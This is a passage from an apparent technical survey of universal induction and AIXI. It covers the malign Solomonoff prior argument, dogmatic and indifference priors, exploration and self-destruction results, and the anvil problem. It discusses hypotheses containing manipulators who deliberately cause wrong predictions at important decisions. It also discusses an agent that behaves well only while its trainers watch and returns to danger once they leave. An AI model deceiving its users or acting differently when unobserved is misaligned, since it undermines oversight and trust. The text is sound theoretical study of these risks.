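| An honest program that selects such data directly | 30 bits | 18–100 |

On these guesses the honest program is 66 bits shorter, which makes it about $7\times10^{19}$ times as probable. But Christiano pointed out that a program able to search many universes for important decisions could search at least as easily for a conspicuous signal that inhabitants had deliberately built. This search would replace the first three steps. The critic agreed that this would save many bits, and guessed that the two kinds of search differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

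Most of what remains is the 20 bits for the last two steps, which concern the inhabitants' motives. Twenty bits means that about one civilisation in a million would try this. Christiano found that fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible, and said that motives were also his main uncertainty. The dispute therefore depends on a few dozen bits that both sides estimated by intuition, and each bit changes the odds by a factor of two.

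### Wyeth's objection and change of mind

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of universal induction, at first rejected the argument, mainly because nobody had proved any of it. Wyeth used the name Predictoria for the universe where people use the universal prior, and Adversaria for the universe of the manipulators. For people in Predictoria, the rival hypothesis amounts to "we live in a simulation that Adversaria controls". Wyeth thought this only added length to a description of ordinary physics. Different simulators would also interfere at different times and in different directions, and every day without interference would count against them all.

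Wei Dai's reply begins with the case in which both universes have the same laws. The shortest program for Predictoria's data then has three parts, and so does the program for a simulation of Predictoria:

$$\begin{aligned}&\text{laws}+\text{Predictoria's starting conditions}+\text{pointer to the planet}\\&\text{laws}+\text{Adversaria's starting conditions}+\text{pointer to the simulation}\end{aligned}$$

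The simulation technology doesn't make the second program longer, because it develops from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the parts have similar lengths, each simulation has about the same weight as the real Predictoria, and Adversaria could run a trillion simulations.

Suppose each universe contains $2^{80}$ places from which a program could read data, all equally easy to point to. Pointing to the real planet takes 80 bits. A trillion simulations occupy about $2^{40}$ places, so pointing to one of them, no matter which, takes only about 40 bits. If one universe in a thousand develops a civilisation like Adversaria's, the manipulators lose ten bits and are still 30 bits ahead, whereas R was 30 bits behind T. These numbers are invented, and the result would change completely if the simulations were harder to point to than a natural planet.

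Dai also argued that the total weight of the simulations need not fall as Predictoria observes more days without interference. The simulators can stop a simulation soon after interfering with it and use the computing power to start a new one from Predictoria's latest state.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth accepts that the argument is plausible but unproven. One reason is that Solomonoff's prior leaves out something people know, which is that any predictor we build will be part of the universe it predicts, so its data will come from a place where someone has built a predictor. The prior gives such places no more weight than the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A hypothesis about manipulators who care only about decision-makers includes most of this information without needing separate bits to specify it. For Wyeth, the question is whether an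 honest program needs more bits to specify such a place directly than it takes to describe Adversaria's physics. Wyeth isn't sure, but thinks it can't need many more, because Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life and so already provides a short description of it. Any advantage the manipulators gain here should therefore be small.

At least part of this mistake would be a prior error, because a prior that included the fact about predictors could do better on the same data. Wyeth had earlier thought it would not be a mistake, because if the universal prior made a simulation probable, people should believe in the simulation too.

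Wyeth also answers Dai's point about uneventful days. A complete hypothesis must specify when the interference happens, and a prior that favours short programs favours moments with short descriptions. Fewer than $2^k$ moments have descriptions shorter than $k$ bits, so such moments become rarer as time passes. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody is interfering. But description length grows very slowly with time, so people might still have reason to worry for many years, especially around important decisions.

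Wyeth lists many other conditions. Adversaria must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care strongly about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations attempting the same thing. Predictoria must be computable, and its people must be able to work out what the manipulators want. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

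### Limits on manipulation

The limit on the number of mistakes a universal predictor makes includes those that manipulators cause, but manipulators can choose when those mistakes happen. Forty mistakes in a lifetime would be an excellent record for a predictor, unless a hostile party had chosen which predictions it got wrong.

Readers of Wyeth's post discussed whether a simpler predictor would be safe. One proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which keeps a similar limit on total error. Another replied that a program containing an agent with its own goals could predict well enough to stay within that limit and still make deliberate errors when they matter. This reader offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how a limit on errors could rule that out. A limit on running time would also exclude exact simulations of our universe, because they would take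 an enormous amount of computation.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers telling the predictor what Wyeth says it doesn't know, which is that its data go to a predictor. This removes one advantage of the manipulators, but they could still build so many copies of the predictor that most predictors with the same data belonged to them. The copies wouldn't have to be simulations, since a civilisation with many galaxies could set up real planets as "zoos" and interfere with them at the right moment. Giving more weight to predictors whose decisions matter more might help, but someone would first have to know which parts of the universe matter. A reader adds in the discussion that a long period of observation before the predictor's first use is no defence, since attackers would make their hypotheses differ from the truth only after that period.

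Other prediction methods may have the same problem. David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the conclusion doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction and follows from a more general argument. Any agent has reason to expect interference if it thinks most observers with its evidence are probably in simulations, whether or not it measures program length.

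Limits on computing power may protect real predictors better than a limit on errors does. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses the objection that manipulators must understand a predictor well enough to control it while using less computing power than it does. If understanding the predictor takes as much power as running it, no program the predictor can run will contain successful manipulators. According to a reply there, such gaps in computing power are common because algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, though a manipulating program would have to predict more efficiently than the predictor that runs it.

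## AIXI with a prior that punishes every deviation

The rival law about the sun agreed with the truth until day 10,000, when a single observation refuted it. An agent that chooses its own actions may never make the observation that would refute a false hypothesis. Two hypotheses can make the same predictions about how the agent behaves now and differ only about what would happen if it behaved differently. If it never does, its data can't distinguish them. The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which can keep making a mistake that lowers its reward forever, even though its prior gives the truth positive weight.

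### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite list, and the environment responds with a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history.

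AIXI's hypotheses are programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. A program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, as in Solomonoff's prior. Given the actions, the total weight behind a series of percepts is

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_{1:t})\text{ begins with }e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which the agent supplies. This $\xi$ is in effect a weighted average of all computable environments, in which environment $\mu$ has weight $w_\mu$.

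The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, after history $h$, is the discounted reward it earns there on average:

$$V_\mu^\pi(h)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2r_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. AIXI, which no computer can run, follows the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. To find its next action, it would have to consider every possible future, weight each one by $\xi$, and assume it will choose the best action at each later step given what it will have seen by then. This calculation accounts for the value of information, so AIXI resembles the patient bandit agent, except that its hypothesis class contains every computable environment.

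*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in any particular environment. Because the average uses AIXI's own prior, this optimality doesn't show that the prior is a good one.

### Accurate predictions about its own actions only

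AIXI inherits a version of Solomonoff's guarantee. If $\mu$ is the true environment and the agent follows a policy $\pi$, then with probability one

$$V_\xi^\pi(h)-V_\mu^\pi(h)\to0,$$

so the agent learns what its policy is really worth. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives this from the theorem on merging opinions. While the agent follows $\pi$, its actions and percepts form a single sequence, and $\xi$ gives any such sequence at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability.

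This kind of learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the agent learns only about the consequences of actions it takes. AIXI can therefore keep undervaluing a policy it never tries, like the bandit agent that gave up on the new option. AIXI can do this from the first step, without the early bad luck that the bandit agent needed.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior with exactly this effect. Choose any policy $\pi$ that a computer can follow, such as "always take the first action on the list". Let $\nu$ be an environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ as long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

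$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows, and only their ratio matters. Leike and Hutter call this prior *dogmatic* because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to $\pi$, however arbitrary $\pi$ is.

Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Then $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave its percepts the same probability, $\nu(h)=\xi(h)$, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ is

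$$\frac{\tfrac12\nu(h)}{\tfrac12\nu(h)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi(h)}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$ this is about 0.91. It is 0.91 at the start, after a thousand steps and after a billion.

If the agent continues to follow $\pi$, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, just as it would be with the ordinary prior. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing from $\nu$ and at most 1 from $\xi$, because no reward is higher than 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

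$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon},$$

or about 0.09. AIXI conforms as long as it expects more than 0.1 from $\pi$, and considers anything else only when it has almost nothing to lose.

Suppose the first action on the list always gives a reward of 0.2 and every other action always gives 1. AIXI soon predicts the 0.2 perfectly. It then takes the first action forever, unless its estimate falls below 0.1 in the first few steps. Leike and Hutter give another example, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows $\pi$ and averages 1/3, while random guesses would average 1/2. An agent that maximized only its next reward would learn at which steps $\pi$ is wrong, expect no reward from following it at those steps, and try the other answer.

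The dogmatic prior is a universal prior in which every computable environment, including the true one, keeps at least 1/20 of its weight in $\xi$. The agent never runs out of data and applies Bayes' rule without error. Dividing the true environment's weight by 20 would raise the upper bound on a pure predictor's total log loss by about 4.3 bits, but the same change can cause AIXI a loss at every step forever. AIXI's false hypothesis never loses weight, because it makes no wrong predictions about the results of the actions AIXI takes.

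One harmless deviation would be enough to correct the mistake. After a deviation, $\nu$ predicts a reward of 0 with certainty, so any other reward refutes it and leaves the agent with the ordinary mixture. Data about all the actions would therefore correct the mistake almost at once, but no amount of data from the agent's own choices will. The mistake is a prior error because the agent makes it without any bad luck or misleading observation.

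### A prior that makes every action look the same

Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* makes AIXI indifferent to which actions it takes, instead of deterring deviations. Suppose the agent maximizes reward over only its first $m$ steps and has two actions, 0 and 1. The prior comes from a machine that reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the actions. For example, if the tenth bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's tenth action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program.

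All $2^m$ patterns of swaps have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach the environment are equally likely to be any of the $2^m$ possible series, so its choices don't affect its expected reward. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own swap bit and earlier steps carry no information about it. The machine has to be chosen to suit the agent's lifetime, though, because the result no longer holds if the agent cares about more than $m$ steps.

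For prediction, the invariance theorem limits how many extra mistakes a change of machine can cause. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such theorem is possible for AIXI. For any computable policy, they can find a machine that makes AIXI imitate it so closely that the two have almost the same value in every environment. In 2000, Hutter had described the choice of horizon (how far ahead the agent looks) as the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

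The result also affects the measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores a policy by its value in $\xi$. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition if it uses the same machine as the test, but it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it uses a different one. On some machines, a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whichever universal Turing machine defines its prior, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not set AIXI apart. Wherever a rival would act differently from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after the rival's.

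### Would a natural machine avoid the problem?

One can reply that nobody would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind both priors are unnatural, but it is harder to find a rule that excludes them. One could extend Hutter's test for a natural machine by requiring short translators both to and from the reference machine. The indifference prior fails this test if the agent's lifetime is long, because its machine needs $m$ extra bits to run ordinary programs.

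A rule about translator length would have to be extremely strict to exclude the dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter calculate that this prior's machine can imitate the ordinary one with a translator of at most 4 bits when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the ordinary machine and the policy $\pi$, which can be a very short program such as "always take the first action". A machine with a 4-bit translator can therefore mislead AIXI permanently, whereas the machine that made a predictor wrong 100 times in a row had a 200-bit translator.

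There is some reason to expect AIXI to do better with a natural machine. Every universal prior gives $\nu$ some weight. But if $\nu$'s program is 30 bits longer than the one for ordinary physics, $\nu$ stays about a billion times less probable while the agent follows $\pi$, like the rival law about the sun. Since no reward is higher than 1, such a small risk could outweigh only a tiny advantage from deviating. Another program of about the same length gives a reward of 1 forever after the same deviation, so the two programs' effects on the agent's choice should roughly cancel. This argument is plausible, but it isn't a theorem, and stating one would require an agreed definition of a natural machine, which doesn't exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as an example of why AIXI may never learn to act optimally.

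A natural machine can't prevent every failure. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets a weak version of this standard, which requires this only on average over time. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it doesn't, whichever universal prior it uses.

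Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which one action always pays 1/2 and the other starts a long detour without any reward. The detours get longer over time, so that each one uses up nearly all the value of the agent's future. If AIXI kept taking them, then by the on-policy guarantee it would eventually expect almost nothing whenever it started one. But AIXI never gives the true environment less than its original weight $w_\mu$, and in that environment it could get 1/2 by staying, so it must expect at least $w_\mu/2$ from its best plan. This is a contradiction, so AIXI must eventually stop taking detours. In a second environment that is identical up to that point but then makes the other action pay 1, AIXI still collects 1/2 forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

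*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a numerical example. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action giving 0 forever, considers early starting steps more likely than late ones, and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, a plan that includes one try of the uncertain action is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it gives 0 forever rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again and won't find out if it starts giving a reward of 1 at step 5,000.

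Giving up can be the right choice under a sensible prior, as it can for the patient bandit agent. Orseau's result therefore describes a loss that every agent of this kind incurs by valuing the present over the future. The dogmatic prior causes a far larger loss that has no such justification.

### Agents that keep exploring

If the agent explores too little, one can make it explore more. Occasional random actions may not be enough in general environments, because some rewards appear only after a long series of unusual actions. The agent has to commit to an experiment for as long as it takes to earn nearly all the value it cares about.

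Thompson sampling, which bandit agents also use, can do this. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for such a period, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the average gap between this agent's value and the best attainable value shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. The result holds for any prior that gives each environment some weight, including a dogmatic one. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture. The agent then acts for a whole period as if there were no hell, so it eventually deviates from $\pi$ and discovers that nothing terrible happens.

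The extra exploration can greatly reduce reward. Leike and colleagues describe an agent that has one good option and $n$ doubtful ones. The good option always gives a reward slightly below 1. One doubtful option gives exactly 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. Suppose there are 1,000 doubtful options and the good one gives 0.99. Over 1,000 rounds, an optimal Bayesian takes the good option every time and gets 10 units less reward than an agent that knows the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 500 doubtful options before it finds the best one, and gets about 500 units less.

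Thompson sampling can also keep making bad excursions forever, though less and less often. A stronger standard requires the gap itself to shrink to zero with probability one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets this standard, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. The more Inq expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

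*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gets close to the same result with a much simpler rule. The agent takes a random action with a small, constant probability and otherwise chooses the action with the highest predicted return. It predicts returns directly, without a model of the environment. Its value eventually stays within any margin of the optimal value chosen in advance, provided its hypothesis class contains the correct predictions of its own returns. This condition is hard to satisfy because those returns depend on the agent's own behaviour, but Kim and Lee describe a known mathematical construction that satisfies it.

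### The price of trying everything

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent's performance with the best it could still achieve from its current situation. If the agent falls into a trap where every reward is 0 whatever it does, all its actions are equally good and it counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that the standard gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. The agent even has to explore them to meet the standard, since any of them might contain a treasure.

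If the hell environment $\nu$ is real, AIXI with the dogmatic prior never deviates and does as well as any agent could. The Thompson sampling agent eventually deviates and gets no reward from then on. The same deviation would correct an agent that wrongly believed in hell, but an agent can't tell beforehand whether its belief is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this danger is general, assuming that the true environment offers no heaven, meaning no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. In any situation that the agent can recognise and that keeps recurring, an agent that meets the stronger standard must try every computable series of actions infinitely often. If it stopped trying one of them, it would fail in a computable environment that matches all its experience so far but gives the maximum reward forever after one more try.

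Some of these experiments could destroy the agent. If each attempt at a series of actions has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying it, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. Because the attempts never stop, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it loses the ability to make them. Cohen and colleagues call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could no longer find any way to destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

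One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high.

Most of the conflict disappears if the environment lets the agent recover from any mistake. Leike and colleagues show that in such environments, under mild conditions on discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per step relative to an agent that knew the environment from the start shrinks to zero. Much of the research on learning agents similarly assumes that the agent can always return to any state it has left. Cohen and colleagues object that methods built on this assumption may fail catastrophically in the real world,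 where some mistakes are permanent.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human. When Mentee expects to learn enough from an experiment, it lets the mentor choose the actions. The rest of the time it maximises expected reward, as AIXI does. Its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. A mentor could also free it from a dogmatic prior, because the mentor would refute the hell hypothesis the first time they deviated from $\pi$ without being punished. But Mentee is not guaranteed to do better than its mentor. It is only as safe as the mentor's choices, so someone has to find a mentor who already knows which experiments to avoid.

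## Whether AIXI could learn that an anvil would destroy it

A mentor can keep an agent away from deadly experiments without the agent understanding why they are deadly. Some critics think AIXI could never understand why, however much it learned. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *anvil problem*, someone builds a computer powerful enough to run AIXI and puts it in a robot's head. The robot learns physics, medicine and much else, and then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

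The worry arises because each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that reads AIXI's actions and prints its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. But the robot's actions come from a computer inside the world, where an anvil can hit it. No program can describe that computer exactly, because AIXI isn't computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class doesn't include the full truth about the robot.

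### An unrealistic prior or too little experience

The argument over this example brought the distinction between bad priors and small data sets into the discussion of universal induction. In 2014 the writer Rob Bensinger set out the case against AIXI in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and an invented defender of AIXI called Xia. In the comments below it, he points out that people can predict roughly how a new drug or an injury will affect their minds. He argues that AIXI could never do this, even with unlimited computing power and "arbitrarily large supplies of representative data", because "it has an unrealistic prior".

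Bensinger had also argued that a better method must exist, because humans don't drop anvils on their own heads. A parent replied that their children would have been seriously hurt by this kind of mistake long ago if nobody had watched them. Bensinger agreed that a good agent needs "large, representative data sets" as well as the right design. He thought the key question was whether AIXI "ever grows up into a consistently rational agent". He said his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began with no conception of death but eventually acquired one.

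If Bensinger is right, no amount of experience will correct AIXI's mistake about the anvil, so it counts as a prior error under the unlimited-data test. A toddler's mistake about a volcano, by contrast, is mostly data error because more experience will correct it.

### What a careful upbringing could teach

Xia thinks that training would solve the problem. One of Xia's examples uses AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a length $l$ and a running time $t$. AIXItl is also missing from its own hypothesis class, because it needs roughly $t\times2^l$ computing steps for each decision. In the example, AIXItl's builders attach a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors as a 0 or a 1. Xia also wants AIXI's trainers to stage harmless damage. For example, they could stick a magnet to a fuse and let AIXI watch its right arm slow down.

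The trainers would also lower AIXI's reward slightly whenever it lifted an anvil above its head or walked towards a volcano. Universal predictors generalise extremely well, so after encountering eight dangerous things that hurt more as it got closer, AIXI should expect the ninth to hurt as well. Xia argues that AIXI need not understand death if it reliably avoids whatever would kill it.

One of three AIXI specialists who sent Bensinger anonymous comments argued that the problem is a lack of data, and the argument didn't depend on giving AIXI any special training. The specialist wrote that any learner may drop an anvil on itself if it hasn't yet learned that this is bad, and that knowing its own algorithm wouldn't help. Humans don't fully understand their own workings either. AIXI only has to predict how its observations and rewards depend on its actions. For that purpose, an end to all observations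 is the same as seeing black forever with the worst possible reward, and AIXI's hypotheses include every computable sequence of that kind.

The specialist gave a similar answer about changes to the robot's hardware. If someone rewires the robot at step 718 so that the first action has the effect of the second, AIXI faces another computable environment, which its hypothesis class already contains. The specialist added that AIXI explores no more than its expected reward justifies, so it might be easier to raise than a human teenager.

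Rob B has several objections to the training plan. The agent learns what its trainers consider dangerous, so it may ignore dangers they have overlooked. Small punishments near the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom, and an agent that values information may jump to find out. It may also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and return to the cliff once the trainers leave. A much larger punishment might deter the agent, but only if the punishment were about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn.

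These are reasonable worries about any agent that learns from rewards. They are mostly about data, since the training cases differ from the cases the agent will later face. Bensinger makes two further arguments about AIXI's prior.

### A fixed link between experience and the world

All of AIXI's hypotheses treat a percept as whatever the environment program prints. AIXI can't revise this rule, so although it can consider any program, it can't consider different views of how its experience depends on physical processes. Bensinger wants an agent to have *bridge hypotheses*, such as "what I see depends on the state of these circuits", and to revise their probabilities as evidence comes in.

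The scanner doesn't change this, because AIXI always plans as if its future actions will result from a correct calculation based on everything it has experienced. AIXI may perfectly predict the extra bits the scanner gives it, but it still can't expect a blow to its memory to change that calculation.

The other argument is that a program that prints all the data so far and then signals an end needs an extra instruction, so it is longer than some program that prints the same data and continues. Xia proposes adding a third symbol, 2, to mean death, and deleting every program that prints anything else after a 2. Rob B replies that programs that print a 2 would still be longer, and that nothing in AIXI's past would favour them. As with the rival law about the sun, death then stays less probable than continued experience until the anvil lands, by a factor of about a million if the instruction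 takes 20 bits.

The length argument seems the weaker of the two, because it assumes that an ending has to be an exception added to a program about experiences. A Bayesian statistician in the discussion pointed out that AIXI's programs can model an entire universe, including states in which the agent no longer exists. Such a program might simulate physics and print whatever arrives in the part of the robot's memory that receives the camera's signals.

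When the anvil smashes that memory in the simulation, the program either prints nothing more or prints whatever the broken parts contain, depending on how it reads the memory. Making it keep printing normal pictures of the laboratory would take extra instructions. As with "green" and "grue", which continuation is simpler depends on how the rest of the description works.

AIXI could therefore learn more from near-misses than Bensinger allows. If damage to each of eight parts has removed that part's function, a program needs extra bits to make an exception for damage to all eight at once. Another reader proposed running a single AIXI on several machines in different cities that share their data. Each time a machine failed, the agent would lose its senses and its ability to act in one city. Once it had experienced losing each part of itself, it could naturally extrapolate to losing all the machines.

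A third reader suggested that two identical AIXIs might recognise each other after studying themselves in mirrors. Someone replied that an AIXI wouldn't learn about death even by watching its twin be destroyed, because its own input would continue and the event would be just another observation. The reader then imagined several copies of AIXItl in one room, each able to read the others' inputs. If an anvil fell on one copy, the others would see its input turn to garbage and might conclude that an anvil would do the same to them. Bensinger's argument about the fixed link is strongest here, because AIXI has no hypothesis in which it is one of the things it observes. It therefore can't reason "I am like them", as a person can after seeing someone else die.

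### Death as missing probability

The dialogue takes for granted that ordinary AIXI can't represent the end of its own experience, so that someone would have to add death to its hypotheses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that death is already there. As with Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop printing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as AIXI's probability of dying at that step. After history $h$ and action $a$, it is

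$$L_\xi(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a).$$

The interpretation is natural because AIXI's policy chooses an action only after it receives a percept. If no percept comes, AIXI never acts again.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly like the risk of entering a state with a reward of 0 forever. Suppose an action kills the agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a steady reward of 0.5. The action's value is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, even though no hypothesis contains a symbol for death or assigns it a reward.

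This means that whether the agent avoids death depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever another action is worth more than 0. If someone subtracts 1 from every reward, a steady reward of 0.5 becomes −0.5. Death still counts as 0, so the same agent now seeks it. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the behavior of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1. An AIXI that drops the anvil might therefore have accurate beliefs about it but the wrong range of rewards. The error would then come from neither its prior nor its data.

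AIXI's hypothesis class includes death, at least if death means an end to percepts. Whether AIXI avoids the anvil then depends on how much probability it gives to dying. Suppose AIXI now earns 0.5 per step and expects to earn 0.6 if it survives the blow, perhaps because a smashed camera would no longer have a dirty lens. Dropping the anvil on its head is worth $(1-p)\times0.6$ per step, where $p$ is the probability it gives to dying. It will avoid doing so only if $p$ is more than one in six.

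### Why survival looks like safety

AIXI's estimate of its risk of death can fall the longer it survives, even if the actual risk stays the same. Suppose its environment kills it with a probability of 1 per cent at every step, whatever it does. Compare the true hypothesis with a safe version, which sends the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills. The risky hypothesis assigns each percept AIXI receives only 0.99 times the probability that the safe one does, so the odds on the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one fall by 1 per cent with every step AIXI survives.

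If AIXI starts at 99 to 1 in favour of the risky hypothesis, the odds are even after about 457 steps. After 1,000 steps they are about 234 to 1 in favour of the safe one, though the chance of dying at the next step is still 1 per cent.

Martin and colleagues prove that, while AIXI lives, the odds it assigns to a risky environment against its safe version can never rise, and that they fall whenever it survives a real risk. In any computable environment, if AIXI goes on living, the probability it assigns to dying at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true risk. Only AIXI's own death could be evidence for the risky environment over the safe one, and AIXI can't learn once it is dead.

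AIXI handles the evidence correctly here. Suppose ten million agents face environments drawn according to the 99-to-1 prior. About 9.9 million of them are in the risky environment, where about 427 survive 1,000 steps. All 100,000 agents in the safe environment survive. Someone who met a random survivor would be right to think it was almost certainly in the safe environment, and each survivor is right to think the same about itself.

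The 427 agents still in danger therefore suffer from data error, because they had the correct prior and applied Bayes' rule correctly. Their likelihoods include the chance of dying, so they account for how their data arose, unlike the agent whose friend silently left out the tails. But more data of the same kind will make them more confident that they are safe. The bandit agent that overestimated a new option kept trying it and soon discovered its mistake. An agent that underestimates a deadly risk can also keep taking it, but it would die making the observation that would correct its estimate.

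This growing confidence is on-policy, like the rest of AIXI's learning. In another example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI can either take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, it becomes sure that it will survive as long as it keeps acting the same way, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

Until AIXI drops the anvil on itself, all its evidence about the result comes from other events, such as injuries, failed machines and the deaths of other beings. This complicates Bensinger's test, since no agent can have representative data about its own death. Human adults haven't experienced death either, but they pass the test because they treat what happens to other bodies as evidence about their own. That link has to come from the hypotheses they bring to the data. Without such hypotheses, an agent may learn nothing about its own future even from a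 large data set, such as observations of a thousand smashed robots.

### Recomputing past choices

Hutter has long maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. A reader of Rob B's dialogue who had discussed the problem with Hutter says he expects AIXI to form a model of its body by watching itself act through its own camera. Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter points to human history, since people believed in immaterial souls for thousands of years and mostly got along fine. After a long disagreement, Wyeth and Hutter found that they had been making different assumptions about how AIXI behaves after an action it didn't choose.

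Suppose engineers put an electrode in the robot's computer and make it move its arm to the right when AIXI would have moved it to the left. The usual extension of AIXI to such cases records the action as "right" and chooses the best next action. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing a game badly. The friend's bad moves are not evidence about the rules of the game. Since the record and the camera both show a move to the right, AIXI has no mismatch to explain.

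In Wyeth's alternative, the agent ignores the record of its actions. It uses its past percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen at every earlier step, and treats those choices as its actions. The history then contains "left" while the camera shows the arm moving right. The first such mismatch rules out every program in which the arm always moves as the agent chose, and programs in which the electrode interferes gain weight.

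Let $\mu$ be an environment, let $f$ be any rule, possibly random, for replacing the agent's chosen actions with others, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment with this interference built in. Wyeth proves that when $f$ corrupts the recalculating agent's actions in $\mu$, the agent receives every series of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI that acts freely in $\mu_f$, and so has the same expected reward. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is already one of AIXI's hypotheses, so the agent can learn about interference with its choices as it would any other fact about the world.

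Wyeth argues only informally that the agent will avoid the anvil, since the theorem doesn't show this. The engineers first tamper harmlessly with the agent's computer, and the agent learns how physical events there change what its body does. It then generalises that a falling anvil would interfere permanently, perhaps leaving it with a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth accepts that even this agent never literally believes that its choices depend on its computer, and that merely seeing other computers might not teach it anything about itself.

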